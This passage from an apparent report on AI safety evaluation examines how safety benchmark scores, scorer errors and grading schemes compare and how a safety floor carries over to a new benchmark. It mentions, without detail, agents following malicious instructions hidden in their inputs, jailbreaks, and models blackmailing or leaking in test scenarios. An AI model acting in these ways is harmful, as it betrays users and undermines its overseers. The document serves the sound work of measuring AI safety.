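Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check the scorer by hand on a small sample, such as 100 answers. That would expose a scorer that had stopped working but miss smaller changes. If 10 of the 100 answers are harmful and the scorer catches nine, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 2% to 6%, people would have to label about 380 harmless answers from each version.

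A scorer's missed harms take more work to find than its false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the scorer flags 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 288 answers in total, and people can read those in a few days and find the 198 false alarms. The ten harmful answers it missed are among the other 9,712. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided this search by labelling only flagged answers, so it couldn't measure how much harm its first scorer had missed. A developer can shorten the search by reading the answers that a second scorer flags, but won't find any harm that both scorers miss.

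## Studies of whether scores from different benchmarks can be compared

Even if scoring were perfect, the same system could have a harm rate of 2% on one benchmark and 20% on another. Benchmarks differ in the harms they cover, the difficulty and mix of their test cases, how they calculate the final score and how many attempts they allow. A developer who set a floor on one benchmark and tests a later version on another has to know how much of any change in score comes from these differences.

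### Agent-safety benchmarks that disagree

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked. They ran the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, on only five models, too few to support a conclusion. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed the other three. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

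| Model | R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | InjecAgent (attacks resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful tasks not completed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

AgentHarm, R-Judge and InjecAgent ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse ranking, the correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because two halves of the same benchmark ranked the models almost identically. Each benchmark used its own scorer, which may explain some of it.

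The benchmarks could all be accurate, because declining a harmful task, ignoring a hidden instruction and spotting danger in a record are different skills. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama-3.1-8B may rank first partly because it fails at harmful tasks it attempts. If so, an update that only improved its tool use could lower its safety score.

Comparisons of a few models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation disappeared with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

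*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 benchmarks and finds that 24 measure safety but not usefulness. Only four combine the two in one metric or test explicitly for over-refusal.

Chatbot benchmarks also give conflicting results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A single underlying "safety" quantity explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three quantities, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

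Those names may be premature. The two benchmarks in the contextual-harm group are the only ones that detect refusals by matching fixed phrases, and the four in the refusal group are the only ones scored by language models. The groups could therefore partly reflect differences in scoring methods. Rescoring all the answers with one method would show how much of the grouping remains.

### How far safety scores follow capability

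If more capable models always scored higher on a safety benchmark, an updated model could pass by learning more facts. Wang and colleagues compared safety scores with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that the correlation depends on the metric. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was +0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of unsafe and harmless records that the model judges correctly. The correlation was only +0.16 for the share of harmless records judged correctly, although both metrics were calculated from the same answers.

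A combined capability score from MMLU and GPQA (difficult science questions) had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, so it may not be a general pattern.

After adjustment for this knowledge score, AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The 95% interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so one would hope for a strong correlation. This correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

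### How always answering "unsafe" beats five models

R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity, here the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57, below that baseline, although all five had some ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records, but its F1 of 0.702 was only 0.012 above the baseline.

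F1 has this flaw because it does not directly count the harmless records the program clears. Balanced accuracy counts them, and the program scores 0.5 on it, the same as guessing.

The flaw gets worse if the mix of records changes. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, the program's F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.33 when 20% are unsafe and 0.89 when 80% are. o3-mini's recall, calculated from its published scores, is about 55%, so its F1 would be about 0.71 on a benchmark with 80% unsafe records. If the minimum F1 were 0.7, the program would fail on R-Judge but pass on that benchmark, where it would rank far above o3-mini.

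How unusable answers are counted can affect a score even more than the formula. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its score rises to 73.7% if the unusable answers count as safe and falls to 12.3% if they count as successful attacks. A developer who requires a score of 50% therefore has to specify how to count them.

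### Different requests and different numbers of attempts

The mix of requests can change a harm rate even if the models, scorer and formula stay the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry group MLCommons tested eight models with published weights on 264 dangerous requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The models received the requests first in plain form and then as jailbreaks.

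The models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crimes and 20.31% of those about sexual content. The same models would therefore average 3.4% unsafe answers on a benchmark with nine violent-crime requests for every sexual-content request, and 18.4% on one with the opposite ratio. Jailbreaks raised the rate for violent crimes to 16.67% but lowered it for sexual content to 17.67%, so no single multiplier converts results on plain requests into results under jailbreaks.

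Scores also depend on how researchers choose the requests. MLCommons started with about 12,000 requests, tried them on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems answered unsafely. Among these, it favoured requests that most systems had answered safely. The overall harm rate of 11.08% on plain requests applies to this selection and can't be read as the rate for dangerous requests in ordinary use.

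More attempts per request raise the attack success rate, but the size of the increase depends on how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while model B always gives one to a tenth of the requests and never to the others. With one attempt per request, both have a rate of 10%. With 50 attempts, A gives at least one harmful answer on 99.5% of requests, while B still does so on 10%. A developer needs to know how the risk is spread to convert a limit for one attempt into a limit for 50.

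Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the answers became more random.

Agents that act in several steps have the same problem. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) searched many likely runs for each request. On requests where all four models had behaved safely in the usual single run, the safest model still behaved unsafely in about 12% of runs, weighted by their probability.

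### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons avoids some of these problems by dividing a system's rate of violating answers by the rate of a fixed reference system. The reference is the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | More than 0.5 but less than 1.5 times |
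| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

Suppose 3% of a model's answers are violating. If the reference's rate is 2%, the ratio is 1.5 and the model gets a grade of Fair. If the reference's rate is 4%, the ratio is 0.75 and the same model gets Good.

The advantage of a relative grade is that it can stay the same when the difficulty of the requests changes. If new requests double every system's rate, the model's rate rises from 3% to 6% and the reference's from 4% to 8%, so the model's grade stays Good. Under a fixed limit of 5%, the model would pass on the old requests and fail on the new ones.

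The ratio also cancels some scorer errors. A scorer that misses half of all violations halves both rates, which does not change the ratio. False alarms, however, push the ratio towards 1. If the true rates are 1% and 4%, the ratio is 0.25 and the model should be graded Very Good. A scorer that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers would measure 10.8% and 13.2%, for a ratio of 0.82 and a grade of Good.

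Maple and colleagues acknowledge that grading removes only the error that all systems share. Judging by their figures, the remaining error could be large. Their scorer wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set, but flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack in the benchmark. Its false-alarm rate must have been very different on the two sets.

A relative grade has a serious weakness as a safety floor because it sets no fixed limit on harm. A model can earn Good with a rate of almost 6% when the reference's rate is 4%, and with almost 30% when the reference's rate is 20%. If MLCommons picked a safer reference for its next release, an unchanged model could drop a grade.

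The reference rate is also uncertain. If the reference gave five violating answers to the 264 plain requests, its measured rate would be 1.9%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.4%. A model whose own rate was exactly 3% could then be graded anywhere from Good to Poor. The one absolute grade, Excellent, requires no violations in 264 plain requests, which shows only that the true rate is below about 1.1%. A developer who wants to use these grades as a floor should add a fixed cap and test it on many more requests.

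### How educational tests are linked

Exam boards face a similar problem every time they replace last year's paper. Their strictest solution is equating, which converts scores so that the two tests are interchangeable. In a simple version, the same students sit both papers. If 80% of the students score below 70 on the old paper and 80% score below 64 on the new one, the board treats 64 on the new paper as equivalent to 70 on the old one.

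Equating two tests usually has five requirements. The tests must measure the same thing (the construct) and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetrical, so that if 70 on the first test converts to 64 on the second, 64 on the second converts to 70 on the first. No test taker should have a reason to prefer one test (equity). The conversion must also be the same in every population, such as boys and girls.

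Safety benchmarks often fail these requirements. R-Judge and AgentHarm measure different things, so no conversion between them could count as equating. Even tests with identical content can fail the reliability and equity requirements if they differ in length. Suppose an update has a true harm rate of 2%, and it passes a test if at most 1% of its answers on that test are harmful. It has a 40% chance of passing with 100 requests and about a 1% chance with 1,000, so its developer would prefer the shorter test.

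The correlation between two benchmarks' scores can also depend on which models are included. When Wang and colleagues left out one company's models at a time, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. A score conversion based on one group of companies' models could be badly wrong for another group's.

Tests that can't be equated can still be linked in weaker ways. Calibration puts tests of the same construct on one scale even if they differ in reliability or difficulty, such as reading tests for different ages. Concordance matches scores on tests of similar but not identical things, as American universities do with the SAT and the ACT. Prediction estimates one score from the other and isn't symmetrical. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the old test has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average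 on the new one. Predicting the old score from a new score of 1.6 gives 1.28, not the original 2.

A table that converts scores between two benchmarks is little evidence that the scores are comparable, because anyone can make one for unrelated tests by matching ranks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are better candidates for conversion than most pairs, but even with their correlation of 0.89, predicting a model's score on one from its score on the other has a typical error of 0.46 standard deviations. That may be accurate enough to tell a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but not to decide whether an update has taken a model below a strict minimum score.

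### One scale for many benchmarks

The most ambitious attempt to link AI benchmarks concerns capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model with a capability of 2.5 should score 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and 27% on one with difficulty 3, if both benchmarks have a slope of 2. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

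The method needs models that were scored on several benchmarks, because they link the benchmarks to one another. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so the researchers dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

Researchers tested the combined benchmark scale against the length of the tasks that a model can complete. When they fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, the scale explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But the scale hides specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

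A single scale of this kind wouldn't work for safety, because a model that refused everything would score well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Separate scales for harmful answers and over-refusal are more promising.

Even with separate scales, predictions near a strict floor would be a problem. Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared error in the scores, so predicting a safe-answer rate of 98.5% when the true rate is 99.5% counts the same as predicting 51% when the true rate is 50%. The first error is much worse for safety because it implies a harm rate of 1.5%, three times the true rate of 0.5%.

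Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply a similar formula to individual requests instead of whole benchmarks. Each request has its own difficulty, so models can be compared even if they answered different requests. On models left out of the fitting, 25 well-chosen requests estimated the overall score for refusal strictness with a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random requests. A developer could use this method to screen frequent updates for large changes, but the error is nearly five times a 1% limit, so updates near the floor need a direct test. The researchers caution that the same requests may not remain informative for future models.

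### Moving a floor to a new benchmark

Developers replace benchmarks because old ones become too easy, leak into training data or omit new harms. If they change everything at once, they can no longer apply the minimum score set on the old benchmark. In version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 points, and in version 1.0 by 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and scorer had all changed. Running some of the same models on both versions would have provided a basis for comparing the scores.

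Scores are easier to link for AI systems than for students in one respect, because the same version can take both tests without getting tired, and it won't remember the first if the developer resets its memory. The developer should run both benchmarks on the same saved versions, with the same scorer and number of attempts. Some of these versions, such as rejected updates, should fall below the floor, because versions that all pass easily show little about where to set the new limit.

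Suppose the limit on the old benchmark is 1% harmful answers, and a version at that limit gives harmful answers to 3% of requests on the new benchmark. The new benchmark seems three times as hard, but that estimate may be rough. With 1,000 requests on each benchmark, that means 10 and 30 harmful answers, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6. With 10,000 requests on each, the range narrows to 2.4–3.8.

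The ratio may also differ between versions. If it averages 3 but ranges from 1.8 to 5, a version with 3% on the new benchmark could have an old rate of up to 1.7%. To keep the old floor, the developer has to set the new limit at 1.8%, which ensures an old rate of at most 1%. But a typical version with an old rate of 0.7% would then score 2.1% and fail. More data can reduce the uncertainty about each ratio but can't remove real differences between versions.

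The developer should then check the link on systems that were not used to estimate it. Leaving out random versions is too easy a check, because neighbouring versions of one system are so alike. A harder check is to estimate the link on early versions and test it on later ones, or to leave out a whole family of models. The most important result is how many versions that breach the old floor would pass the new limit. If none of ten such versions passes, the true share that would pass could still be as high as 26%.

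The developer also has to run both benchmarks while versions still score differently on the old one, because the ratio can't be estimated once every version scores zero there. A leak of the old benchmark's answers causes a more dangerous error. Versions that have learned the answers may score 0.5% on the old benchmark and 4.5% on the new one, which gives an apparent ratio of 9, and the developer would wrongly raise the limit to 9%. Versions trained before the leak give a safer estimate.

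If the new benchmark adds a harm that the old one never covered, such as an agent deleting files, the floor for that harm can't be derived by linking scores between the two benchmarks. The developer has to set that floor separately, based on how much damage the harm would do, and keep testing the old harms against the old floor.
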